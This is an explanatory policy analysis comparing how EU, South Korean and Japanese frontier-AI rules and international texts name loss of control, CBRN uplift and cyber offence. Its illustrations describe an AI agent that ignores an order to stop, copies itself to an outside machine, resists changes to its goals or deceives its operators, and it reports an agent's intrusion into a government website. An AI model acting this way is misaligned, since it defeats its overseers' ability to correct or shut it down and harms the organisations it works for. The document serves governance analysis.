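# How EU, South Korean and Japanese frontier AI rules name loss of control, weapons and cyber risks

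## The documents compared and what it means to name a risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The European Union, South Korea and Japan each have rules or official guidance for such models. These texts differ in legal force, in whom they address, and in how precisely they describe what could go wrong. A legislator can list particular dangers, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon, or demand safety in general terms and leave developers and regulators to work out which dangers count.

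Policy on frontier models often addresses three dangers: people could lose control of a model, a model could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) harm, and a model could carry out cyberattacks. A developer knows it has to look for one of these dangers if a rule names it. But if the rule mentions only safety or fundamental rights, someone has to argue that those words cover the danger, and a developer may disagree.

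Most of the texts are less than two years old, and several changed during 2026. The table shows the status of each at the end of November 2026.

| Text | Addressed to | Binding? | Version to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, among others | Yes | Act of 2024 with the Digital Omnibus changes of 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of models with systemic risk | No, companies choose whether to sign | 10 July 2025 |
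| Korean AI Basic Act | AI businesses and the state | Yes | As amended by Act No. 21311, fully in force since 21 July 2026 |
| Korean enforcement decree | AI businesses and the state | Yes | As amended, in force since 21 July 2026 |
| Korean safety notice | Businesses whose AI meets the decree's three conditions | Only once adopted | Draft of August 2026, later status unconfirmed |
| Korean safety guideline | The same businesses | No | 22 January 2026 |
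| Japanese AI Act | Chiefly the state, which may investigate and guide AI companies | Yes, but without penalties | Act No. 53 of 2025, amendment in preparation |
| Japanese guidelines under that Act | Those who develop and use AI | No | 19 December 2025 |
| First Japanese AI Basic Plan | Government ministries | Superseded | 23 December 2025 |
| Second Japanese AI Basic Plan | Government ministries | Commits the government only | July 2026 |
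| J-AISI evaluation guide | Developers and providers of AI systems | No | Version 1.20, 7 July 2026, in Japanese |

### The EU: a binding act and a voluntary code

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds companies directly. Its tiers for general-purpose models depend on training compute, the total number of elementary arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train a model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) describes two thresholds. Above 10^23 operations, a developer must meet transparency requirements and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10^25, the model counts as one with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents,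 and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *AI View* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to December 2027, as described by the Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column for businesses. The delay applies to particular uses of AI, while the duties for frontier models have their own timetable.

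The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks leaves open which risks a developer should look for and how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies both. Independent experts led its drafting, in a process with many interested parties that the Commission ran under Article 56 of the Act, according to *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), in which South Korea's AI Safety Institute announced its Korean guide to the Code. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, address every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, addresses only developers of models with systemic risk. It lists four specified systemic risks that a signatory must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

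Signing the Code is voluntary, so the word "must" applies to fewer developers in the Code than in the Act. Signatories gain what CSET calls a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators treat adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and, as Korea AISI points out, may face a heavier burden in proving that they have done so. When the Code appeared, Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

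### South Korea: an act, a decree, a draft notice and a guideline

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Korea Legislation Research Institute's statute database lists the original as Act No. 20676, promulgated on 21 January 2025 (KLRI 2025). It also lists an amended version, Act No. 21311, promulgated on 20 January 2026 (KLRI 2026), two days before the Act came into force on 22 January. Part of the amendment applied at once. The rest, mainly on public-sector use of AI, took effect with a revised enforcement decree on 21 July 2026, according to the timetable in the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

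*South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a hierarchy of three layers below the Act. The government's enforcement decree sets thresholds and procedures, notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT prescribe how to comply, and non-binding guidelines from the same ministry provide methods, examples and forms for applying the notices.

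Article 32 of the Act is the central provision for frontier models. It requires an AI business to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the life of its system, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the minister. Article 32 leaves the detailed method to a ministry notice, the safety notice. That notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the ministry its comments. BSA asked the ministry to hold the notice back, mainly because a working group the ministry had launched in March was still reviewing the Act, including Article 32.

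On 21 July, the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행* that the decree and subordinate notices were taking effect. BSA's letter, written a month later, shows that the safety notice was not among them. The ministry may have adopted it since August, but this is unconfirmed. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), an overview of Korean duties from 14 November, sets out the Act and the decree without mentioning the notice.

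The safety guideline, by contrast, is final. The ministry released it on 22 January 2026, the day the Act came into force, according to *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy database. It explains how to tell whether the duty applies and to whom, and how to identify, evaluate and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks. So Korea has had the non-binding guideline for most of a year without, as far as the August letter shows, the binding notice that ranks above it. BSA complained that the draft notice does not make clear how it relates to the guideline.

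Much English commentary describes older drafts, which differ materially from later ones. The ministry published a draft decree on 8 September 2025 and drafts of two notices and five guidelines on 17 September, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). According to Baker Botts's summary, the 2025 safety notice gave a company seven days to report a serious incident. The August 2026 draft allows 24 hours for a first report, with follow-up reports due seven and 15 days after that.

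More changes are coming, although few of them concern frontier safety. 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported for the news agency Newspim that the Cabinet cleared a further amendment on 13 October 2026. From April 2027, it will require those who build training data in government projects to share it. A more relevant bill is still pending. Kim Sung-won and nine other members of the National Assembly proposed it on 3 August to let the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious danger to national security or public safety. According to the summary by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, the sponsors argued that the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate separate scheme for high-risk models and cyber threats. Article 32 already imposes a separate safety duty on very large systems, but the bill shows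 that some Korean legislators consider general wording insufficient.

### The 10^26 threshold

Article 32 applies only to systems that meet three conditions in the decree. A system's training must have used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total, it must apply the most advanced AI technology, and it must be liable to have a broad and serious effect on life, bodily safety or fundamental rights.

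The Korean compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the European threshold. In July 2025, CSET already counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the EU's systemic-risk tier. In Korea, a ministry official told reporters in January 2026 that no AI at home or abroad met the criteria, and described the duty as a precaution against more powerful future systems (ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026)). That statement does not cover models released later. Because the Korean conditions are cumulative, a system could pass 10^26 operations and still be exempt if it did not meet the others. For at least the first year, the government is also in principle holding back investigations and fines.

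The draft notice counts operations from all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose), but lets a company leave out computing that did not contribute substantially to performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define "substantially". It also objects to the rule that a company whose substantial modification brings a system within scope takes on every duty under Article 32. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is then 1.01 × 10^26, and if the other two conditions hold, the second firm could have to carry out a full risk assessment of a model whose training data it has never seen, while the first firm would have no duties under the article. BSA wants a company that modifies a system to be responsible only for the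 risks its own changes create. It also asks the ministry to attach the duties to models, as the EU does, since hundreds of different systems can contain the same model.

The condition about broad and serious effects means a company has to judge how dangerous its system is before it knows whether the law obliges it to assess the danger. No counting rule can remove this difficulty. A list of named risks would give the company something to check against, but it has only life, bodily safety and fundamental rights to go by, so it has to decide for itself how widely to look for risks.

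### Japan: a promotional act, government plans and evaluation guides

Japan's AI Act, formally the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Deployment of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology, became law in May 2025. Its main purpose is to encourage AI development and deployment. The government may investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but the Act contains no penalties, and critics consider the state's authority under it weak, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. On 19 December 2025 the government issued non-binding guidelines under the Act for the proper development and use of AI.

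Four days later, on 23 December, the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, the policy programme that Article 18 of the Act provides for. A second plan replaced it about half a year later, in July 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), attributes the quick replacement to the rapid spread of agentic AI, systems that plan, act and correct themselves in pursuit of a goal. The longest part of the new plan lists measures for the government to take and identifies the lead ministries. It often mentions companies, as users to encourage or partners to involve, but a Cabinet plan cannot by itself impose obligations on private developers.

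The English version of the second plan is provisional and refers readers to the Japanese original for accuracy. Only the complete Japanese text can therefore support a claim that the plan leaves out a risk. The first plan no longer describes current policy.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body that works on methods for testing AI, addresses companies more directly. Its main guide offers developers and providers basic ideas to consult when they evaluate the safety of their systems. J-AISI published the guide in September 2024 and revised it on 7 July 2026, adding evaluation perspectives and example test items for AI agents, according to the guide's web page, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024). The page offers the current version, 1.20, only in Japanese. The English translation is of version 1.00, which is almost two years older. J-AISI's overview of Japanese policy, *AIセーフティ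 ファクトシート 2025* (2026), dates from 31 March 2026, before both the revised guide and the second plan.

Japan's position may soon change again. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to amend the AI Act. According to Jiji Press, the bill would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. The government has not yet completed the bill or submitted it to parliament.

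### The three risks in plain terms

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Suppose a company has an AI agent manage its servers. The staff notice that it is deleting the wrong files and order it to stop, but it has already copied itself to a machine outside the company's network and carries on from there. This differs from misuse by a criminal or a state because nobody in the example wanted harm.

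*CBRN uplift* is help from an AI model that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm easier to cause or more severe. Suppose a man with a little laboratory training tries to make a toxic gas and fails. He describes the failure to a model, and the model identifies the step that went wrong. The amount of uplift depends on what he could have done without the model, so a diagnosis that would otherwise have taken a trained chemist gives him much more uplift than a fact he could have found in any library.

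*Cyber offence* is the use of an AI model to carry out or assist attacks on computer systems. For example, a criminal could use a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network, write a program that exploits it and lock the patient records. Protecting a model from thieves who break into the developer's computers is a separate matter, but legal texts often cover both under cybersecurity. The fourth duty in Article 55 of the EU Act, for instance, is about protection, so the word "cyber" in a rule is weak evidence that the rule covers attacks by a model.

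A single incident can involve more than one named risk. Australia's government disclosed that OpenAI had notified it in September 2026 of an AI agent's intrusion into a government website, as 김 reports. The intrusion was a cyber incident, and if no person had instructed the agent to do it, it was also a failure of control. A rule that names only one of these risks might cover the incident or miss it, depending on how an official describes it.

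### Four ways to treat a risk, and who has to act

A legal or official text can deal with each of these risks in one of four ways. The scale below is only for comparing the documents and has no official standing in any of the three jurisdictions.

The weakest way for a text to cover a risk is through a *general clause* alone. The clause uses a broad term such as safety, life or fundamental rights, and the reader has to argue that the risk falls under it. The Korean decree's condition about life, bodily safety and fundamental rights is one such clause. It takes more argument to show that this condition covers a model that has evaded its operators but not yet hurt anyone than to show that it covers a chemical weapon, which kills people.

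A text may instead *mention the risk as a concern*, describing the danger in recognisable words, perhaps in an introduction or a statement of policy, without attaching a test or duty to it. Japan's second AI Basic Plan, for example, mentions the worry that agentic AI could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them on its own. A developer who ignores such a mention breaks no rule, but it can guide officials when they interpret vaguer provisions elsewhere.

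The risk may also appear as an *example in voluntary guidance*, which suggests what a developer could test and sometimes how. The example test items in the J-AISI guide are of this kind. A company can follow them, adapt them or not use them, although a regulator or customer may later ask why it didn't use them.

The strongest treatment makes the risk a *category that the developer must assess*. The developer must examine the risk for each model in scope, even if it believes the answer is obvious, and be able to show that it did. The four specified systemic risks in the EU Code belong here, although the list binds only signatories. Other developers above the threshold still have the Act's general duty to assess systemic risk. A duty to take preventive measures against a named risk, like the one in the outline of the Japanese bill, would rank at least as high, because a provider can hardly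 choose measures against AI-driven attacks without first examining what its model can do.

The classification is based on the wording of each text, not on its reported purpose. In January 2026, Kyunghyang Shinmun wrote in *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* that Korea had introduced the safety duty with the possibility of uncontrollable AI in mind. That may well have been the drafters' intent, but companies have to comply with Article 32 and the decree as written, so a newspaper's account of the motive does not add a risk category to them.

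A document can describe a risk at length but assign the work of addressing it to the state. On 6 November 2026, Korea's national AI strategy committee announced a task force on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which is to identify ten tasks for the government's action plan by June 2027. Another task force is to prepare recovery scenarios for failures at AI data centres by March (Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*). This work may lead to rules for companies, but it does not currently change what a developer must test before a release. Article 32, by contrast, places the work on the company from the start and also leaves it much of the choice of which risks to address.

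## International texts that had already listed these risks

Two international documents listed risks from frontier models before the EU, South Korea and Japan completed most of their current rules. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, released a code of conduct in October 2023. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued a joint statement in Seoul in May 2024. Neither document binds developers, and their lists of risks differ.

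### The seven risks in the Hiroshima Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models and generative AI. It sets out eleven actions. Under the first, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Their methods should include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and independent outside tests. When designing the tests, organisations "commit to devote attention" to seven risks "as appropriate".

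The Code lists CBRN risks first. It describes them as the ways AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons, which is uplift as defined earlier. The word "including" means that help for a state's weapons programme also counts.

The next item is "offensive cyber capabilities", such as the ways a system can enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The Code adds that such capabilities can also serve defence and might be appropriate to include in a system. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws therefore has to weigh these uses against each other, but the Code doesn't require it to remove the ability. The Code's sixth action covers the security of the developer's own servers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

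The Code does not use the term "loss of control". Its closest item is the risk from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". In the earlier example of the agent that manages a company's servers, this item covers the copying but not the refusal to stop. It also covers a model that trains another model at its developer's instruction, which involves no loss of control. The Code does not mention human oversight or the ability to shut a model down.

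The other four items are risks to health and safety, harm to individuals and communities through bias or breaches of privacy, threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity. The health and safety item mentions tool use and the capacity to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. A runaway agent that disrupted a power grid would fall under this item because of the damage, regardless of why the agent was out of control.

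Under the third action, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of their safety and security evaluations and the results of red-teaming. This gives the list some practical effect, because a developer that followed the Code in full would have to show outsiders what it had tested. But the Code lets jurisdictions implement its actions in their own ways and provides no sanction for developers that ignore them.

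### Chemical and biological weapons and human oversight in the Seoul statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) records what governments recognise and plan to do, and contains encouragement for developers. It calls two kinds of danger from frontier models "severe risks".

One is the capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This is narrower than the Hiroshima item because it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and help to states, and "meaningfully" excludes trivial help. But it expressly includes delivery, so advice on dispersing an agent from a drone would count even if the model didn't help make the agent.

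The second danger is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The statement lists three routes: circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval. This is much closer to loss of control than anything in the Hiroshima Code. A model that deceives its operators falls within the Seoul wording even if it never copies itself. Because replication and adaptation count only when they lack approval, the wording also excludes the authorised training run that the Hiroshima item covers. The word "propensity" extends the danger beyond what a model could do to what it tends to do unprompted.

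The statement does not mention cyber offence. It refers to "malicious adversarial attacks" only when discussing how robust a model's safeguards are, so the phrase means attacks on the model.

The ministers postponed setting the level at which a risk becomes severe. They planned to identify thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers' statement contains no threshold that a developer could apply.

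### How the EU, South Korea and Japan stand to the two texts

The Hiroshima Code can fairly be credited to both Japan and the EU, though Japan has the closest connection to it. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, when the group launched the Hiroshima Process at its May summit, and the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished Code that autumn. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member states, and Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, counts it among the parties behind the Code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also published the text as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).

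South Korea is not a G7 member and did not write the Code. Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Friends Group, which began in May 2024 as a voluntary group of governments that share the spirit of the process. Japan's government counted 60 participating countries and regions in December 2025, but that count did not name them, so it does not show whether South Korea is one of them.

All three took part in the Seoul statement, which lists South Korea and Japan among its ministers, alongside the EU's representative. South Korea, which has the weakest documented link of the three to the Hiroshima list, hosted the Seoul summit and co-chaired it with the United Kingdom seven months before its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Act's drafters are therefore very unlikely to have chosen general wording because nobody in government had heard of a model evading human oversight.

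### What entered the domestic texts

The EU adopted much of the Hiroshima vocabulary in recital 110 of its AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and later included a separate list of risks in the Code of Practice. Japan's guidelines differ from one another in how they name these risks.

Japan's communications and economy ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business. The first edition appeared in April 2024 and merged three older sets of guidelines. Version 1.2 dates from 31 March 2026 and was still the latest in August, according to a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). The guidelines are non-binding and distinguish between AI developers, providers and business users.

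*AI事業者ガイドライン* (総務省・経済産業省, 2026) reproduces the Code's risk list in Japanese for developers of advanced AI systems, a term it defines in the words of the Hiroshima Process. All seven items are in Part 3, which is for developers, including CBRN, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication, along with the remark about the defensive value of cyber capabilities. Under the guidelines, every business should also keep AI controllable by people where the system's nature and use require it, which goes beyond the Hiroshima list.

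The latest revision seems to have weakened the instruction attached to the list. The ministries issued version 1.2 as a mark-up of version 1.1, and the sentence that introduces the Code contains "it is desirable to refer to" followed by "should comply with". On the cover, the new version number and date come before the old ones. If this sentence follows the same order, "desirable to refer to" is the current wording. A change to the annex also suggests a weaker instruction. In its contents, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) lists the annex section on the Code as matters to be complied with in developing advanced AI, while 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) lists it under the Code's own title.

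The guidelines refer only the developer of an advanced model to the full list. A firm that merely builds a service on someone else's advanced model should instead follow the Hiroshima guiding principles, a companion text whose twelve principles call for risk assessment but name none of the three dangers.

The guidelines also expect developers that follow the Code to join a reporting scheme that the G7 agreed on with the OECD's help. Developers check their own compliance and publish the results. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, including nine Japanese companies.

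The other Japanese guidelines, those of 19 December 2025, are based directly on the AI Act, which requires them to follow the intent of international norms. A planning paper, 内閣府's *ＡＩ法に基づく適正性確保に関する指針の整備について*, named the Hiroshima documents and the OECD's AI principles as models, but the guidelines do not include the list of risks. Their full text, which the government circulated to hospitals with 厚生労働省's *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）* (2026), tells businesses that develop or provide AI products to use international norms, and a footnote identifies the Hiroshima Code as one of them.

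Another footnote repeats, almost word for word, the Code's advice to combine red-teaming with other testing methods and to use both internal and independent external tests. It omits the list of what to test for, which comes next in the Code. The guidelines do ask businesses to assess the risk that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes. They do not mention CBRN weapons or self-replication, and the closest they come to loss of control is a request to prevent unintended behaviour and malfunctions.

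| | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Seoul statement, 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 | Japan's guidelines of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical and biological only | As in the Hiroshima Code | Not named |
| Cyber offence | Named | Not named | As in the Hiroshima Code | Named, as misuse of AI for cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Self-replication and training other models | Evading human oversight | As in the Hiroshima Code, plus controllability by people | Unintended behaviour and malfunctions only |

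It is unconfirmed whether any South Korean law, decree, notice or guideline cites the Seoul statement, but the decree's third condition for the safety duty uses neither of the statement's two categories.

### Does accepting a list abroad name the risks at home?

A government whose rules are called vague could point to these documents in reply. It would argue that by writing or accepting a text that plainly describes the dangers, it agreed that they are among the risks of frontier models. Its domestic rules require safety or refer to international norms, and it should be taken to mean the same thing by "safety" at home as it does abroad. On this argument, the domestic rules already name the risks, and a separate list would only repeat them.

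Japan can make this argument best, since it led the Hiroshima Process and its AI Act ties the December guidelines to international norms. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, also supports taking the international texts seriously. It describes the wider policy package that contains the Code as the first of its kind agreed by the G7's leaders, and as a promising signal of international alignment.

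A state may accept an international text that lists a risk without clearly requiring developers to examine that risk. Suppose a Japanese company trains an advanced model and decides not to test whether it can help someone make a nerve agent. If the company consults only the December guidelines, it will find no mention of chemical weapons. To conclude that it should run the test, it would have to follow the footnote to the Hiroshima Code, read the first action there, and decide that "as appropriate" includes its own model. The company could decide differently at any of these steps, and the Code itself allows for differences between jurisdictions.

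The argument is weaker still when it relies on the Seoul statement, which sets out what governments recognise. If accepting the statement were enough, all 27 countries would have named these risks in their domestic rules on 22 May 2024, including any that had no AI rules. Even if the statement's categories were read directly into South Korea's Article 32, they would add evasion of human oversight and help with chemical and biological weapons, but not cyber offence or radiological and nuclear weapons.

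The objection is much weaker when a domestic guideline copies the list. The company in the example would find chemical risks in Part 3 of the AI Guidelines for Business, a Japanese-language document that its own government addresses to developers like it. It doesn't matter to the company that the words came from the G7. Japan has therefore named CBRN, cyber offence and at least one form of loss of control in domestic guidance, though someone who read only the December guidelines would wrongly conclude that it hasn't.

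The copy has no binding force. The company may read the list and decide that nerve agents are not its concern without breaking any rule, especially if the ministries now only consider it desirable to refer to the Code. The Guidelines for Business therefore count as voluntary guidance on the four-step scale.

International acceptance of a risk can still help an official interpret a general clause. If a model copied itself to another server without permission during a test in South Korea, and nobody was hurt, the developer could argue that life, bodily safety and fundamental rights were never at stake. The official could reply that South Korea has recognised unapproved replication as a possible severe risk since May 2024. That is a reasonable argument about what safety means, but the developer could contest it, and the Seoul statement would not have required the developer to run the test.

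## General definitions of risk in the three regimes

When a rule doesn't name a danger, a developer has to rely on the rule's definition of risk. That definition determines whose interests matter, how serious the harm must be, and whether unforeseen harm counts. The EU, South Korea and Japan differ on these points, so the same model can pose a risk under one text but not another.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

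Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the succession of businesses that build on a model.

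These conditions exclude many risks. If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the right dose of a medicine, the patient may die, but much weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. By contrast, only very capable models can guide an amateur through the hard steps of making a toxin, and every product built on such a model may inherit the ability.

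It is less clear whether the definition covers discrimination. A model that ranks women below equally qualified men violates a fundamental right, and thousands of employers may use it. But simple hiring software has the same fault, so a developer can argue that this risk, too, falls outside the definition.

Recital 110 gives a non-exhaustive list of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also cites risks identified in "international approaches", repeating most of the Hiroshima list and adding unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. All three risks compared here therefore appear in the Act itself. The recital helps interpret Article 55 but creates no duty of its own. A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice would find it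 hard to deny that CBRN harm can be a systemic risk, but it could still deny that its own model poses such a risk, and the Act does not prescribe tests to settle the question.

### Two routes to a systemic risk in the Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turn this definition into a procedure. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to follow two routes to identify systemic risks.

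One route is an open search, in which the signatory lists risks that could stem from its model, based on the types of risk in Appendix 1.1. These types repeat the interests in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must consider general information, such as research and incident databases, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. It then analyses characteristics of each risk, such as its nature and sources, and decides which risks are systemic.

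The other route has no such filter, because Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to identify all four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A developer that considers its model very weak at biology cannot drop CBRN at this stage. It must still analyse the risk, and may well find that it is low. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the depth of scrutiny and the detail of the documentation should match the risk.

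Appendix 1.3 divides the sources of risk into three groups, which are capabilities, propensities, and affordances together with other sources. A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do. For the agent that manages a company's servers, skill at copying software is a capability, a tendency to resist changes to its goals is a propensity, and the administrator's password it holds is an affordance. Without the password, the same model would be much less dangerous. For this reason the Code, although it applies to models, also requires signatories to consider the software and computing resources that people can reasonably be expected to combine with them.

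Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias among the propensities. A signatory therefore has to consider whether bias could contribute to a systemic risk, but does not have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in itself.

Two of the Code's recitals affect how far the open search extends. According to one, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith by referring to Articles 3(2) and 3(65). This helps with borderline cases, such as whether a risk is severe enough or spreads widely enough, but signatories cannot use it to exclude the four specified risks, which Measure 2.1 clearly covers. The other recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A developer therefore cannot easily dismiss a danger as unforeseeable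 just because no existing model has caused it.

The open search also matters legally for signatories. Samwald and colleagues state among the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could still find fault with a signatory that examined the four specified risks thoroughly but missed a fifth that met the definition in Article 3(65).

### Why discrimination is not on the mandatory list

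The list of specified risks was longer in the first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, which had six entries: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four risks were mandatory. Automated research no longer had its own entry, and large-scale illegal discrimination had moved, with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list of additional risks for potential consideration.

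Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Their main argument was that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, so a code that makes assessing risks to those rights optional appears to narrow the Act it is supposed to implement.

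The argument for the shorter list relies on another part of the same article, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination fits this requirement badly, since it was a problem in software long before frontier models existed. The Act also has separate rules for AI used in hiring and lending, where much of this harm occurs. These are good reasons to treat discrimination differently from CBRN, but not to ignore it. A frontier model used by millions could discriminate in ways that are harder to detect than the bias in a crude scoring formula, and the definition would then cover that discrimination.

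The final text partly meets the objection. Every signatory must start its open search from types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights, so considering discrimination is no longer optional. But a signatory may conclude, after analysis, that the risk is not systemic and take it no further, which it cannot do for CBRN risks.

### Harmful manipulation, the fourth specified risk

Manipulation stayed on the list throughout. Appendix 1.4 describes it as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This covers a model that writes a different false message for each of a million voters, or one that spends weeks talking a single central banker into a disastrous decision. It probably does not cover a swindler who uses a model to deceive one pensioner.

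The risk has no exact counterpart in the international texts. The Hiroshima Code refers to disinformation and threats to democratic values, which describes the damage but not the method. The Seoul statement mentions manipulation, but as one way for a model to evade human oversight, so it concerns a model that deceives its operators rather than one that helps a politician deceive voters.

South Korea's wording could cover manipulation only through its reference to fundamental rights. The first version of J-AISI's evaluation guide, from 2024, addresses manipulation more directly by including the prevention of misinformation and manipulation among its evaluation perspectives. The guide is voluntary and applies to much smaller effects than the EU Code does, since one misled user is enough.

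### Two Korean drafts with different definitions

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act does not define the risks that a company has to identify, assess and mitigate. Nor does the Act define safety, although it uses the word in several provisions. In *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Kim Jong-seong and Hong Jun-ho (2026) argue that this makes it unclear how much a company has to do under Article 32 and when it has broken the law. They also criticise the Act for offering no measure of probability or severity, unlike the EU's AI Act.

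The decree fills only part of the gap. Its condition about broad and serious effects on life, bodily safety and fundamental rights determines which systems the duty covers, but not which risks the company must then look for. The safety notice defines those risks, and its definition changed considerably between two drafts.

The September 2025 draft, as Bae, Kim & Lee summarised it, defined risk as a possible infringement of fundamental rights or danger to public safety from using an AI system. It counted only cases that were "technically foreseeable". The August 2026 draft, which BSA quotes, defines risk as the possibility that a person's life, bodily safety or fundamental rights will be infringed at any stage of the AI life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm.

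| | Draft of September 2025 | Draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected interests | Fundamental rights and public safety | Life, bodily safety and fundamental rights |
| What counts | Possibility of infringement or danger | Possibility of infringement and severity of harm |
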